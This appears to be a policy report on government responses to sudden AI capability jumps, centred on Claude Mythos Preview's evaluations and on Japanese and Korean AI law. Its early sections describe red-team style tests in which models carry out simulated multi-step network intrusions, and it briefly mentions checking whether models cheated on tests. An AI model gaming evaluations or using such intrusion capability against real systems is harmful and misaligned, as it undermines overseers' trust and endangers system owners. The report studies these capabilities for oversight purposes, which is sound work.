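# How Japan, Korea and Singapore Can Respond to Sudden Jumps in AI Capability

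## What a sudden capability jump is and how to time a government's response

Japan, South Korea and Singapore govern artificial intelligence (AI) differently. Japan relies mainly on guidelines, under a law that promotes AI and carries no penalties. South Korea has a general AI statute with binding duties. Singapore publishes voluntary testing tools, backed by older laws for particular sectors. The three systems differ in what they can compel a company to do and in speed. Speed matters most when a developer announces a model far more capable than its predecessors, because officials may have only weeks to react to something they did not plan for.

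Guidelines like Japan's are soft law, meaning government guidelines, frameworks and requests that carry no legal penalty if ignored. Ministries can revise soft law quickly because parliament doesn't have to vote on it. Korea's statute is a framework act, which sets general duties, creates institutions and leaves the detail to decrees and notices. An AI safety institute is a public body that tests AI models and advises government, usually without power to regulate. Britain's is the AI Security Institute (AISI), whose test results feature prominently below.

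A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability reached so far. A capability jump is a rise in what the best models can do that is well above the earlier trend and arrives within weeks or a few months. Fast but steady progress does not qualify. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the field, found that the best score on its index of model capability grew almost twice as fast from April 2024 as in the two years before. That steeper trend lasted long enough for anyone watching to extrapolate it. To recognise a jump, an observer needs results for earlier models on the same test. (A law can sidestep the problem by taking the amount of computation used in training as its trigger, but that is a measure of what went into a model and only indirectly of what it can do.)

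### How evaluators measured Claude Mythos Preview

The American company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. The most direct evidence that it was a jump comes from cybersecurity tests. AISI had built a simulated company network in which an attacker must complete 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full takeover. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the model completed the whole intrusion in 3 of 10 attempts, which no earlier model had ever done. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. On shorter expert-level exercises, which no model could solve before April 2025, Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time.

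With only ten attempts, three successes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%, so the average number of steps is the more reliable figure. The simulated network was also an easy target, because nobody was defending it and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had access to the network, but said it could not tell how the model would fare against well-defended ones. The result is significant because AISI has run the same tests since 2023, as the law firm Stephenson Harwood points out, and could compare Mythos Preview directly with older models.

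A broader measure is the time horizon, estimated by METR, a nonprofit that studies the most advanced AI agents. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes with a given reliability. METR explains its method in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It pays skilled professionals to do software tasks and records how long they take. It then runs the model six times on each task and fits a logistic curve, *p* = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*a* − *b* log *t*))), where *p* is the model's chance of success and *t* is the human time. The 50% time horizon is the value of *t* at which *p* equals one half. The time horizon measures how hard the tasks are, not how long the model can work alone, and models usually finish such tasks several times faster than people.

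METR reported a time horizon of "at least" 16 hours for Mythos Preview, a figure that Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* repeats. METR gave only a lower bound because it has too few long tasks to be more precise, and it considers any estimate above 16 hours unreliable. A month before the Mythos announcement, Cotra (2026) noted in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the preceding model, Opus 4.6, had a time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Because 16 hours is well inside that interval, nobody could show on this measure alone that Mythos Preview was better than Opus 4.6, let alone that it broke a trend.

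Reanalyses of METR's data support this. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, accounted for uncertainty in the human completion times throughout the calculation. The trend's doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant, but a plausible systematic error in the human times shifted individual models' time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Time horizons are therefore good for establishing a trend but poor for deciding whether one new model has departed from it. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, adds that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. The best models passed through the easier range in 2024 and early 2025, so some of the rapid growth in time horizons during that period may reflect the scale itself.

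The remaining measure is the capability index. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into one score, which can keep rising after models have mastered any single test. Anthropic computes its own version, the AECI, from public and internal benchmarks. Its models' scores rose in nearly a straight line up to Opus 4.6, which scored about 153 in February 2026. Mythos Preview scored about 161 in April. Index scores have error bars too. Epoch AI put Google's Gemini 3 Pro at 154, with an interval from 151.5 to 158.4, nearly as wide as the gap between the two Anthropic models. The AECI uses different benchmarks, so that width does not apply to it exactly, but it is reason enough not to rely on a single pair of scores.

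### A single step or a faster trend

Anthropic gained eight points in two months, which would have taken six months at the earlier rate of about 15.7 points a year. Anthropic's own curve fitting gives a larger speedup. If the trend line bends at Opus 4.6, the slope rises from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year, which is 4.28 times as steep. But the steep part of that line is based on little data besides Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, and moving the bend back one model, to Opus 4.5, cuts the multiple to 1.86.

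Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 nine days after the Mythos announcement. It drew a trend line through its eight successive best models up to Opus 4.6 and found Opus 4.7 one point above the line, within the normal error. Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above the same line, which rises by 13.6 points a year, so it was about five months ahead of the trend. The Opus 4.7 result is weak evidence that Mythos Preview was an outlier and progress had returned to normal, because Opus 4.7 was never Anthropic's best model and so could not show where the frontier was heading. It does count against the idea that Mythos Preview had immediately sped up everything else Anthropic made.

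AISI's cyber tests are useful here because they do not depend on Anthropic's scoring. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every 8 months, and by February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, reports that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both did substantially better than either trend predicted. GPT-5.5 also completed the 32-step intrusion in 3 of 10 attempts, the same score as the first version of Mythos Preview. Because two companies' models reached similar results within weeks, a quirk of one company's benchmarks is an unlikely explanation. AISI declined to say whether the two models were an isolated break or the start of a faster trend. Its data could hardly settle the question, because only six of the tasks were eight hours or longer and both models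 solved nearly all of them.

In June, METR (2026) tested the successor, Claude Mythos 5, on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The results were consistent with a "roughly on-trend capability advancement", though the tasks were too easy to establish an upper limit on the model's capability. That fits a single step followed by ordinary progress from a higher base. But METR staff then spent eleven weeks at Anthropic with access to internal data, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) favoured a faster trend. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), AECI scores since October 2025 have grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The multiple drops to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. Outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning, because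 Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) concedes that the public models alone could support a single jump at Mythos with the same pace of progress before and after, but argues that the unreleased models in METR's data rule this out. In *dprkay's Shortform*, forum user dprkay (2026) redrew the chart and got a good fit from a position in between, which combines a jump at Mythos with a slope 1.63 times the old one.

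By the definition above, Mythos Preview was a jump on any of these readings, since it stood well above the trend that observers had been using. The step-plus-steeper-slope account looks the most plausible, though there are too few models to be confident in it. The difference matters to governments because a ministry that needs a year to change its rules can still catch up after a single step. If METR's central estimate holds, however, that year brings about as much progress as two years used to, and the new rule addresses models that are long out of date. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that the acceleration could also compound, as better models speed up the research that produces the next ones.

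### Capability, awareness and release start different clocks

A new AI capability exists before the public hears of it, and the public often hears of it before most people can use it. These dates are reasonably clear for Mythos Preview. Anthropic's staff were already using the model in March 2026, when the company polled 130 of them on how much it added to their output. The public learned of it on 7 April. Anthropic restricted access to partners instead of releasing it widely at once. Those partners included the members of Project Glasswing, which ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* describes as a cybersecurity testing alliance with rival laboratories and other companies.

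Each date matters for a different reason. A developer can lose control of a model, or have it stolen, as soon as the model exists. Political pressure begins with the announcement. The danger from ordinary criminals grows mainly when the model or a rival's equivalent is widely released. Owners of computer systems have until then to repair them, and repairs take time. In the first weeks of Project Glasswing, Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious software flaws, and Anthropic reports that the bottleneck had moved from finding flaws to fixing them.

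A capability can also arrive before people become aware of it. Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two months before the headlines, already completed half of AISI's simulated intrusion on average. Models can improve after the headlines too. In May, AISI tested a later version of Mythos Preview, under the same name, and it completed the 32-step intrusion in 6 of 10 attempts. It also completed a second simulated network that the first version had failed to complete. A government that waits for product launches would have missed that improvement.

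An evaluator with early access can learn of a capability jump weeks before the public does. On 23 September, METR (2026) recorded its observations on Claude Mythos 5.2, which it judged "a substantial step above" an earlier Anthropic model on tasks with checkable answers. It published them 47 days later, on 9 November. A government with similar access could have spent those weeks preparing instead of starting on the day of publication.

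Response time here is the number of days from the public announcement of a new capability or event to a stated government action. The count starts at the announcement because its date is on record and is the same for Japan, Korea and Singapore, apart from time zone differences. However, a government that had advance notice will seem faster than it was, because it began preparing before the announcement. A short response time also doesn't prove that the government acted before any harm occurred.

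### Warning, assessment, binding order and new law

Government responses to a jump fall into four kinds, so a figure for how fast a country reacted means little unless the reader knows which kind it measures.

A warning tells organisations about a danger and urges them to act. It is a form of soft law because nobody has to obey it, and an agency needs only information to issue one. AISI's report on Mythos Preview ended by urging organisations to install security updates, control who has access and keep logs. Such advice is sound whatever the details of the model, so an agency can issue it within a day. A more specific warning depends on what the agency knows, and an agency that learns of a model from the developer's press release can do little more than repeat what it says.

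A government needs longer to find out for itself what a model can do. An assessment needs expertise, access to the model and tests that already exist. According to METR, the roughly 1,000 runs in one time-horizon measurement should take about a day, but equipment fails, tasks need repair, and people must check whether the model cheated, so the process typically takes at least one to two weeks. Publication can take longer still. METR added Mythos Preview to its public list on 8 May, day 31. Deep investigations are slower again. The one METR carried out at Anthropic took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff eleven weeks, and it depended on the company's consent. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, say that these capabilities are also "getting harder to measure".

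A binding order requires a named company or class of companies to do or stop doing something, with a legal penalty for refusal. The main constraint is legal authority, because a statute already in force must cover both the company and the conduct, and officials cannot create that authority in the week they need it. Singapore's Cybersecurity Act, for example, places duties on the owners of critical information infrastructure, the computer systems that essential services depend on. An order to such an owner can make a power company repair its systems, but it does not bind the foreign developer whose model made the repairs urgent.

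A new law can create a power the government lacks, but drafting, committee work, votes and the period before the law takes effect all take time. A framework act offers a partial shortcut. In Korea, the government can amend an enforcement decree, the presidential decree that fills in an act's details, without a vote in the National Assembly. The amended decree binds companies but cannot go beyond what the act allows. Such a decree falls between an order and a new law, and its timing is best estimated separately from both.

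A fair count of response time depends on choosing the right end date. If a minister promises guidance, the count should run to the day the document is published. A law's duties can begin long after the final vote, and companies must comply only from that later date. Bills already in progress are the most misleading case. If a parliament passes an AI law three weeks after a startling announcement, the response time appears to be 21 days, though the drafting may have begun years earlier and had nothing to do with the announcement.

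## Japan's AI Promotion Act, Basic Plan and guidelines

Japan's parliament, the Diet, enacted the country's general AI statute, the AI Promotion Act (Act No. 53 of 2025), on 28 May 2025. It came fully into force on 1 September. The government meant it to supplement the Penal Code and industry-specific laws. The Cabinet Office briefing paper *人工知能戦略専門調査会における検討状況について* (2025) explains that Japan was slow to develop and use AI, while many people there were anxious about the technology. Much of the Act therefore deals with research, shared computing facilities, skills and a new government headquarters. Only a handful of its provisions matter when a model suddenly becomes more capable.

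### What the Act asks of companies and allows the state

Under Article 7, anyone who develops or provides products or services that use AI, or who uses AI in a business, "must cooperate" with national and local government measures, according to the English text (Japanese Law Translation, *Act on Promotion of Research and Development, and Utilization*, 2025). Universities and other research institutes need only "endeavor" to cooperate under Article 6. The Act does not define cooperation or set a deadline for it. It also contains no fine or other penalty, so a company that ignores a request breaches a legal duty but faces no legal consequence under the Act.

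The government's own tools are in Articles 13 and 16. Article 13 requires the government to write guidelines in line with international norms. Article 16, "Research and Study", comes closest to an investigative power. Under this article, the government collects information on AI trends in Japan and abroad, analyses cases in which misuse of AI has infringed people's rights, and considers how to respond. It then gives companies guidance, advice and information, or takes "other necessary measures".

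The clause on trends applies even if no one has been harmed, so officials can study a new model as soon as they hear of it. They cannot make the developer help, because Article 16 gives them no power to demand documents, enter premises or test a model. Article 25 lets the headquarters request materials from ministries, local governments and public corporations, but it may only "ask for necessary cooperation" from anyone else, and only when it finds a particular need. The phrase "other necessary measures" is vague, and the government might rely on it to name an uncooperative company publicly. The government could not use it to impose a fine or a ban, which would need a clear basis in statute.

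The Act thus supports warnings and, if the developer agrees, assessments. It gives no minister the power to order a company to delay, change or withdraw a model.

Article 2 of the AI Promotion Act's supplementary provisions requires the government to review how the Act is working, taking account of international trends and social and economic change, and to take any measures it finds necessary. The provision sets no date, so the government can start a review in the week after a startling announcement or put one off for years.

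### Who decides, and how the guidelines change

The Act places an Artificial Intelligence Strategic Headquarters under the Cabinet. The Prime Minister chairs it, the Chief Cabinet Secretary and the minister for AI strategy are the deputies, and every other minister is a member. The Cabinet Office does its administrative work. The headquarters drafts the Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan, which Article 18 requires, and the Prime Minister takes the draft to the Cabinet for a decision. Changes to the plan follow the same process. The Diet does not vote at either stage, and Cabinet approval should seldom cause delay because the headquarters and the Cabinet consist of the same people.

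On 12 September 2025, the headquarters created two bodies to support it. The Council for the Promotion of Artificial Intelligence Strategy brings together the ministries concerned. The Expert Panel on AI Strategy consists of outsiders and first met a week later. The Cabinet Office's minutes, *人工知能戦略専門調査会（第１回） 議事概要* (2025), list Yutaka Matsuo, an engineering professor at the University of Tokyo, as chair. The members included the director of Japan's AI Safety Institute, several lawyers, and executives from Sony and from Sakana AI, a Japanese AI company. The panel advises, and smaller working groups under it draft proposals. This structure can settle disputes between ministries quickly because all the ministers belong to it, but it gives the state no new power over companies.

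On 19 December 2025, 109 days after the Act came fully into force, the headquarters adopted the guideline that Article 13 calls for. The Artificial Intelligence Strategic Headquarters' *Guideline for Ensuring the Appropriateness of Research & Development and Utilization* (2025) aims to encourage voluntary efforts and deliberately avoids a single standard of appropriate conduct. Each organisation is to respond in proportion to its size, its position and the risks of its AI. Among other things, businesses should identify the risk that criminals will use their AI for cyberattacks, and operators of AI systems should prepare plans to keep services running in an emergency. A footnote extends the guideline to overseas businesses. The guideline has no provision for developers to notify the government before they release a model, and it sets no extra expectations for any level of capability.

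The guideline commits the government to reviewing it "continuously and in an agile manner", and the headquarters can change it with a new decision. Other official guidelines must follow its intent. The most detailed of these are the communications and industry ministries' AI Guidelines for Business, which the ministries can also rewrite without the Diet.

Ministries can revise the business guidelines without going through the Diet, but the current revision shows that this still takes time. An expert group began reworking their section on AI risks in August 2026. By its third meeting, on 26 October, it had moved from a draft list of risks to a draft classification and then to a draft of the basic approach. 日本時事新聞's *AIリスク見直しのWG、3回の会合で分類案へ 事務局資料は3回とも非公開* (2026), a Japanese news report, adds that a summary of that meeting came out only on 17 November and that the secretariat's papers from all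 three meetings remain unpublished. Ministries can add a short notice in days, but they need months to rethink which risks a guideline covers.

### How the second Basic Plan differs from the first

Japan's Cabinet approved the first *Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (Cabinet Office, 2025) on 23 December 2025. The plan sets out work for ministries and imposes no duties on companies. It calls for the government to revise it as needed and "in principle annually". The Cabinet replaced it after 203 days, on 14 July 2026.

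Claude Mythos Preview seems to have been one reason for the new plan. *Japan to enhance global cooperation on AI risks*, a Jiji Press story in Japan Herald, reported that the draft highlighted the growing risk of AI-enabled cyberattacks with models such as Claude Mythos in mind. The government published that draft on 19 June, 73 days after Anthropic announced the model, and the Cabinet approved the final plan 98 days after the announcement. The plan was also a general update on AI agents, robots and employment, so the government spent only part of those 98 days responding to the capability jump.

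The two plans differ most in their governance sections.

| Subject | First plan, December 2025 | Second plan, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Article 16 studies | Study deepfakes and similar misuse, and respond to the risks | Run the studies "in a more agile manner" |
| Frontier models | Evaluate AI models in general | Evaluate "highly capable frontier AI" proactively, to deter threats to national security |
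| The Act itself | No commitment to review it | "Proactively and continuously review" AI rules, including the Act |
| Next revision | As needed, in principle every year | As needed, in principle every year |

*Japan's Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (Cabinet Office, 2026) does not explain how Article 16 studies will become faster. It sets no deadline for starting or finishing a study and no trigger for one, such as a test result above a certain level. Officials could already begin a study at any time, so this part of the plan promises only faster use of an existing power.

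The plan is more specific about evaluation. It makes Japan's AI Safety Institute the centre of a system for testing models, with more staff and a better testing environment, and asks it to collect information on models' cyber capabilities. It also calls for a mechanism to incorporate test results into ministries' rules and guidelines, which could shorten the time between learning that a model is dangerous and warning the public. But the plan does not give the institute the right to obtain models from their developers. The same section includes Project YATA-Shield, the government's cybersecurity package.

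Another new mechanism applies within the government. The headquarters will gather information on technical trends, incidents and test results, and use it to encourage ministries to voluntarily inspect their own AI rules, "including the AI Act". Japan has in effect applied its soft-law method to its own civil service, although the Prime Minister chairs the headquarters.

The review clause mattered most because it put the Act on the agenda three months before a working group took up the question. The July plan went no further, and its governance section creates no legal category for frontier models and announces no duties for their developers.

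The government changed little in the plan's opening chapter between the June draft, the Cabinet Office's *Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2026), and the July text. One addition was a mention of the unauthorized use of people's voices. The business association 新経済連盟 complained in *人工知能基本計画（素案）に関する意見* (2026) that the public had less than a week to comment, and that the December guideline had gone through a similar process. It asked for about a month. Consultation on the plan is optional, so the government could lawfully have skipped it. Skipping consultation would save time for a government that wants to move in weeks, but it would also remove a chance to catch mistakes before they become official policy.

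### The case for guidelines, and a foreign developer that declines

Two government panels, AI戦略会議・AI制度研究会 (the AI Strategy Council and its study group on AI institutions), set out the official case in an interim report in February 2025. The study group had met seven times since July 2024 and heard from 15 researchers and companies. The report recommended a suitable mix of statutes and guidelines, with shared international principles for AI in general and existing industry laws for essential services. It also advised the government to keep studying whether future risks would require further measures.

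Some Japanese lawyers had already asked whether the most advanced models were a special case. *責任あるAIの推進のための法的ガバナンスに関する素案* (殿村, 岡田 and colleagues, 2024), a discussion paper for a project team of the ruling Liberal Democratic Party, pointed out that Europe, the United States and China were all moving towards legal rules for frontier models. Three of its five authors now sit on the seven-member working group that is preparing to amend the Act.

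The case for guidelines is that they can be issued quickly, that errors in them can be corrected, and that companies will cooperate voluntarily. A foreign company that built a dangerous new model and declined to discuss it with the Japanese government would be a hard test of all three claims.

The most solid advantage of guidelines is that the government can issue them quickly. They protect people only once someone acts on them, however, and while a cooperative developer may do so the same day, another may never do so. Guidelines are still useful when a developer declines, because most of those who need to act are in Japan. Banks, hospitals and software vendors have their own reasons to repair their systems, and a quick warning helps them do it sooner, even though it cannot slow down a developer that ignores the guidelines.

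The need to correct errors is a good reason to be careful about what goes into a statute. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took 10^25 operations or more, and California's law uses 10^26. At the working group's first meeting, one member said the amount of computation needed would fall and regulators would have to measure capability too. A ministry could remove an outdated figure from a guideline within weeks.

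Officials can correct an error in a guideline only if they learn of it, and the developer holds most of the information about an unreleased model. If the developer does not answer their questions, officials have to revise the guideline using press releases and other countries' tests. A binding law can also keep much of a guideline's flexibility by leaving thresholds to a cabinet order, much as Korea's act leaves them to an enforcement decree. The risk of error is therefore a strong reason to keep technical detail out of a statute, but it does little to justify imposing no duties at all.

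The most doubtful premise of Japan's approach is that companies will cooperate out of goodwill. In theory, companies tell more to a government that does not threaten them, and there is some evidence for this. Japan launched the Hiroshima AI Process, an international framework for advanced AI, during its 2023 G7 presidency, and by December 2025, 24 organisations had submitted voluntary reports under it. But the count includes only organisations that chose to report, so it is not evidence about those that would refuse.

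In November 2026 the government's working group disclosed that some businesses had not cooperated with studies under Article 16. 日本時事新聞's *AI法見直しの骨子案、罰則は報告や命令に従わない場合に限る 海外事業者も対象* (2026) notes that the group named neither the businesses nor the studies, so outsiders cannot tell whether the refusals were serious or whether the companies were foreign. The disclosure is still an official admission that the words "must cooperate" are not enough to make businesses comply.

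The companies disagree about what should follow. Six gave evidence on 11 November. Anthropic's Japanese subsidiary called voluntary efforts by developers insufficient and supported clear rules and government oversight for the makers of the most advanced models. Google warned against rigid approaches and opposed duties that apply before a company offers a model. The Japanese developer SB Intuitions argued that rules would be unfair if they failed to reach services from abroad, because the burden would fall on the domestic companies that comply. Guidelines have the same flaw, because companies that follow them take on costs that others avoid.

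A binding law would not fully solve the problem. A developer with no office, customers or assets in Japan can ignore a fine about as easily as a guideline. A developer with a large Japanese business can threaten to withdraw its products, which the government wants for its own cyber defence. A law would improve on guidelines most for companies between these extremes, which value the Japanese market but would rather not answer questions. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all have Japanese customers to lose, so this group includes a large share of frontier AI developers.

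### Existing laws that could bind someone

Since the AI Promotion Act cannot compel, any binding order today must come from another statute. Several could apply after a capability jump.

| Law | Whom it binds | What the authorities can do |
|---|---|---|
| Penal Code and the law against unauthorized computer access | People who commit crimes, with or without AI | Prosecute an attacker, though seldom the developer of the model |
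| Act on the Protection of Personal Information | Businesses that handle personal data, including foreign ones serving people in Japan | Order changes, but only in the handling of personal data |
| Banking Act | Banks | Order a bank to improve its operations |
| Telecommunications Business Act | Telecommunications companies | Order a company to improve its operations |
| Electricity Business Act | Power companies and other owners of electrical facilities | Order repairs to facilities that fall short of technical standards |
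| Economic security law of 2022 | Designated operators of essential infrastructure | Screen important equipment before installation and order changes |
| Medical devices law | Makers and sellers of devices, including medical software | Stop the sale of an unsafe device |

Nearly all of these laws apply to the user of AI or the owner of a vulnerable system. Like orders under Singapore's Cybersecurity Act, orders under these laws can get systems fixed but cannot delay a foreign developer's release of a model. The privacy law is the main exception because it can apply directly to a foreign developer, but a model can find software flaws without misusing anyone's personal data.

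The working group also concluded that existing laws already deal with most harmful uses of AI but leave the companies that provide AI services largely uncovered, according to the summary of its papers in 日本時事新聞's *AI法見直し、高性能AIに安全確保の義務と罰則付き命令を検討 政府の作業部会が素案* (2026). One participant added that industry laws apply close to where AI is used, so no rules govern how models are developed and tested.

### The proposal to amend the Act

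The working group held its first meeting on 28 October 2026, 204 days after the Mythos announcement, beginning the review promised in the July plan. Akihisa Shiozaki, a state minister at the Cabinet Office, told members that the government would revise the whole legal framework, including the Act. The minutes, which do not identify speakers, record doubts about Article 16. One participant said voluntary collection of information worked in some respects and failed in others. Another asked whether the government could demand a report when harm was merely likely.

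On 9 November Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi told a conference hosted by France that Japan would review the Act. Two days later officials presented a draft that contained a safety duty for providers, reports to the government, a power to recommend measures, and a power to order them. The outline of 18 November added a larger role for Japan's AI Safety Institute. On 27 November, day 234, the government presented the outline of an amending bill. Jiji Press's *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties* (2026) reports that the bill would require providers of advanced AI services to take measures against cyberattacks, apparently with OpenAI and Anthropic in mind. The government intends to submit the bill to the Diet but has not yet done so. According to an earlier Kyodo News report, relayed in IT之家's *日本政府考虑对前沿AI失控行为设立处罚措施，拟修订法律应对拒不配合的恶意企业* (2026), the full reform plan was expected by the end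 of the year.

The outline of 18 November keeps most of Japan's existing approach. It rejects regulating AI development and use as such, and leaves ordinary risks to guidelines and existing laws. The new duties would cover only models that could play a central part in severe harm, such as cyberattacks, chemical, biological or nuclear terrorism, or dangerous behaviour that nobody intended. Companies that only build another firm's model into their products would probably have lighter duties, because the original provider is better placed to make the model safe.

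Penalties would be indirect. A provider would not commit an offence simply by neglecting its safety duty. The government would first have to demand information or recommend measures, and a penalty would follow only if the company withheld a required report or disobeyed an order. This protects companies from prosecution over an honest misjudgement, but each step takes time in an emergency. Participants at the first meeting had raised the possibility of direct penalties and emergency orders, but the outline proposes indirect penalties and does not list emergency orders among the items for the law.

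It gives no amounts for fines. Faisal (2026), in *Japan Gives Its AI Law Teeth*, reports a maximum fine of 100 million yen (about $628,000) for businesses that disobey orders, up to a year in prison for individuals, and on-site inspections. These figures come from a small technology news site and could change before the bill reaches the Diet. If they are right, the maximum fine would be below California's $1 million and far below the European Union's, which can reach 3% of worldwide turnover. A large developer could easily afford it, so the power to inspect might have more effect.

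The outline addresses the problem of foreign developers more directly than any earlier official text. It says that the law should cover an overseas service if people in Japan use it to a certain extent. It is still unclear how Japan would enforce an order abroad, or how it would treat models that anyone can download and whose makers may be unknown. The capability level at which the duties begin is also undecided.

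The condition about use in Japan is sensible because companies must be able to tell whether the law applies to them, but it creates a separate problem when AI capability jumps suddenly. A model available only to selected partners, as Mythos Preview was at first, may have few or no users in Japan and still be able to find flaws in the software that Japanese companies run. Under the current outline, the duty to report might begin only when the model became widely available, after the weeks when officials most needed the information.

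## Korea's AI Basic Act: duties, powers and the grace period

South Korea already has the kind of enforcement power that Japan is drafting. Its general AI statute, the AI Basic Act, came into force on 22 January 2026. It allows the Ministry of Science and ICT to investigate AI companies, order them to end violations and fine them. The ministry can use these powers when a company has broken, or seems to have broken, one of the Act's duties. Its options after a capability jump therefore depend first on whether any duty covers the new model.

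### Who can change each layer of the rules

The Act leaves much of the detail to three lower layers of rules.

| Layer | Who can change it | Does it bind companies? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act | The National Assembly | Yes | Amending act of 20 January 2026 |
| Enforcement decree | The president, usually on a draft from the science ministry | Yes, within the limits of the Act | Amended decree of July 2026 |
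| Ministerial notice | The science minister | Yes, on matters that the Act delegates | Draft notice of 2026 on safety duties |
| Guideline | The science ministry | No | Five guidelines of January 2026 |

The normal procedure for issuing or amending a decree is too slow for a response within weeks. According to *AI 산업 육성 강화를 위한 AI기본법 시행령 개정안 입법예고* (2026), a briefing by the Korean law firm Shin & Kim, the ministry published its draft of the July amendment on 21 May, and it was due to take effect 61 days later, on 21 July. The original decree took longer. The ministry released a first draft on 8 September 2025, held a 40-day public consultation from 12 November, and had the final text ready on 21 January 2026, one day before the Act took effect.

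A notice should be quicker because the minister can issue it alone, but it can cover only matters that the Act or decree delegates. Guidelines are the quickest to change. As in Japan, officials can rewrite them in days, but companies don't have to follow them. The January guidelines cover transparency, safety, how to recognise high-impact AI, the responsibilities of its operators, and impact assessments.

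### What companies must do

The duties fall on "AI business operators". These include developers, such as OpenAI and the Korean internet company Naver, and businesses that build products on another company's model. Someone who only uses OpenAI's video generator Sora to make a film is a user and has no duties, as Shin & Kim explain in a briefing on the content industry. The Act also covers foreign companies that serve users in Korea.

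Article 31, on transparency, requires a company to tell users in advance that a product runs on generative or high-impact AI, and to label what generative AI produces. It must mark deepfakes (realistic synthetic images, sound or video) especially clearly. The decree adapts these duties to the setting, according to Digital Today's *South Korea to enforce AI Framework Act requiring watermarking of AI-generated content*. A chatbot can display a logo or a notice on the screen. If users can download or share the output, it needs a label that people can see or hear, or a notice combined with a machine-readable mark. The lawyer 이광욱 (2026) adds in *우리 회사 'AI 지도' 그려야* that there are exceptions for AI used only inside a company and for cases where the use of AI is obvious.

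Transparency duties apply to most generative AI services and depend little on a model's capability, so a model that can break into company networks needs the same labels as a weak chatbot.

Article 32 sets out the Act's safety duty for frontier models. Developers of high-performance AI must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life, set up a system for monitoring and handling safety incidents, and submit the results to the minister. The duty applies only to models that meet every criterion in the decree, including training with at least 10^26 operations. *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (Jie, 2026) reports that when the Act took effect, the government believed no model in Korea or abroad met all the criteria. If the ministry takes the same view of a new model, the developer has no safety duty under Article 32.

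A draft notice would add deadlines to this duty for reporting safety incidents. BSA (2026), a software industry association whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, summarised the draft in comments to the ministry on 24 August. A company would have 24 hours from learning of an incident to report it. It would have seven days from that report to describe its first response, and 15 days to explain the cause, the damage and how it would prevent a repeat.

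BSA asked the ministry to delay the notice until an expert group finished reviewing the Act. It also objected that the draft is unclear about whether the 24 hours start when an incident is first suspected or when it is confirmed. That objection is reasonable, because engineers often need days to find out what went wrong. BSA also considers the deadlines too short, and points out that the European Union and California normally allow 15 days for a first report and require faster reports only in the most serious cases.

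Even with these deadlines, the ministry would learn little about a capability jump from reports made under the draft notice. The notice defines an incident as a risk that has materialised or serious harm to public safety. A developer that discovers its new model can attack banks would not have to report this, because neither has happened.

Articles 33 to 35 cover high-impact AI. CSET's *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust*, an English translation, lists ten areas of use:

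- energy supply
- drinking water
- health care
- medical devices
- nuclear facilities
- biometric analysis in criminal investigations
- decisions about individuals, such as hiring and lending
- transport
- decisions by public bodies that affect the public
- the assessment of school pupils

Under Article 33, a company must check before launch whether its AI is high-impact. The ministry's guideline sets a two-stage test, which the lawyer 이근우 (2026) explains in *'고영향 AI'라는 낯선 이름*. First, the AI must be used in a listed area, whatever the company's industry, so a car-parts maker that screens job applicants with AI falls in the hiring category. Second, the effect must be serious. Software that ranks applicants could meet this condition, but software that corrects typing errors in their applications would not. The ranking software may still be covered if a manager simply approves its ranking.

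A company that is unsure whether its AI is high-impact can ask the minister to decide. Asia Economy reported that the draft decree of November 2025 gave the ministry 30 days to answer, but 이근우 warns that the ministry can extend this period. Article 34 requires companies with high-impact AI to plan for risks, be able to explain the system's results, protect users, provide human oversight and keep records. Article 35 only asks them to "endeavor" to assess the effects on people's basic rights, but public bodies must give preference to systems that have been assessed in this way.

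The list consists of uses, so a general-purpose model does not become high-impact AI by getting better at finding software flaws. A power company that let the model control part of its grid might have to comply with Article 34, but a criminal's use of the model to attack that grid would be a police matter. The Act allows a presidential decree to add areas to the list. The ministry has added none, and it said in January that no domestic service yet counted as high-impact AI, though highly automated vehicles might in future. In the government's view, therefore, two of the three sets of duties did not apply to anything when they came into force.

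Under Article 36, a foreign company with no address or office in Korea must appoint a domestic representative if it passes any one of three thresholds. According to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a guide for American exporters, these are total revenue of 1 trillion won (about $662 million) in the previous year, revenue of 10 billion won from AI services in that year, or an average of one million daily users in Korea over the last three months of that year. The representative is the ministry's contact in Korea, submits the safety results required by Article 32, and handles requests about high-impact AI.

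All three thresholds use figures from the previous year. Established developers are already large enough to exceed them, but a young company that released its first successful model in March could serve millions of Koreans for the rest of the year before it had to appoint anyone because of its user numbers.

### From suspicion to a fine

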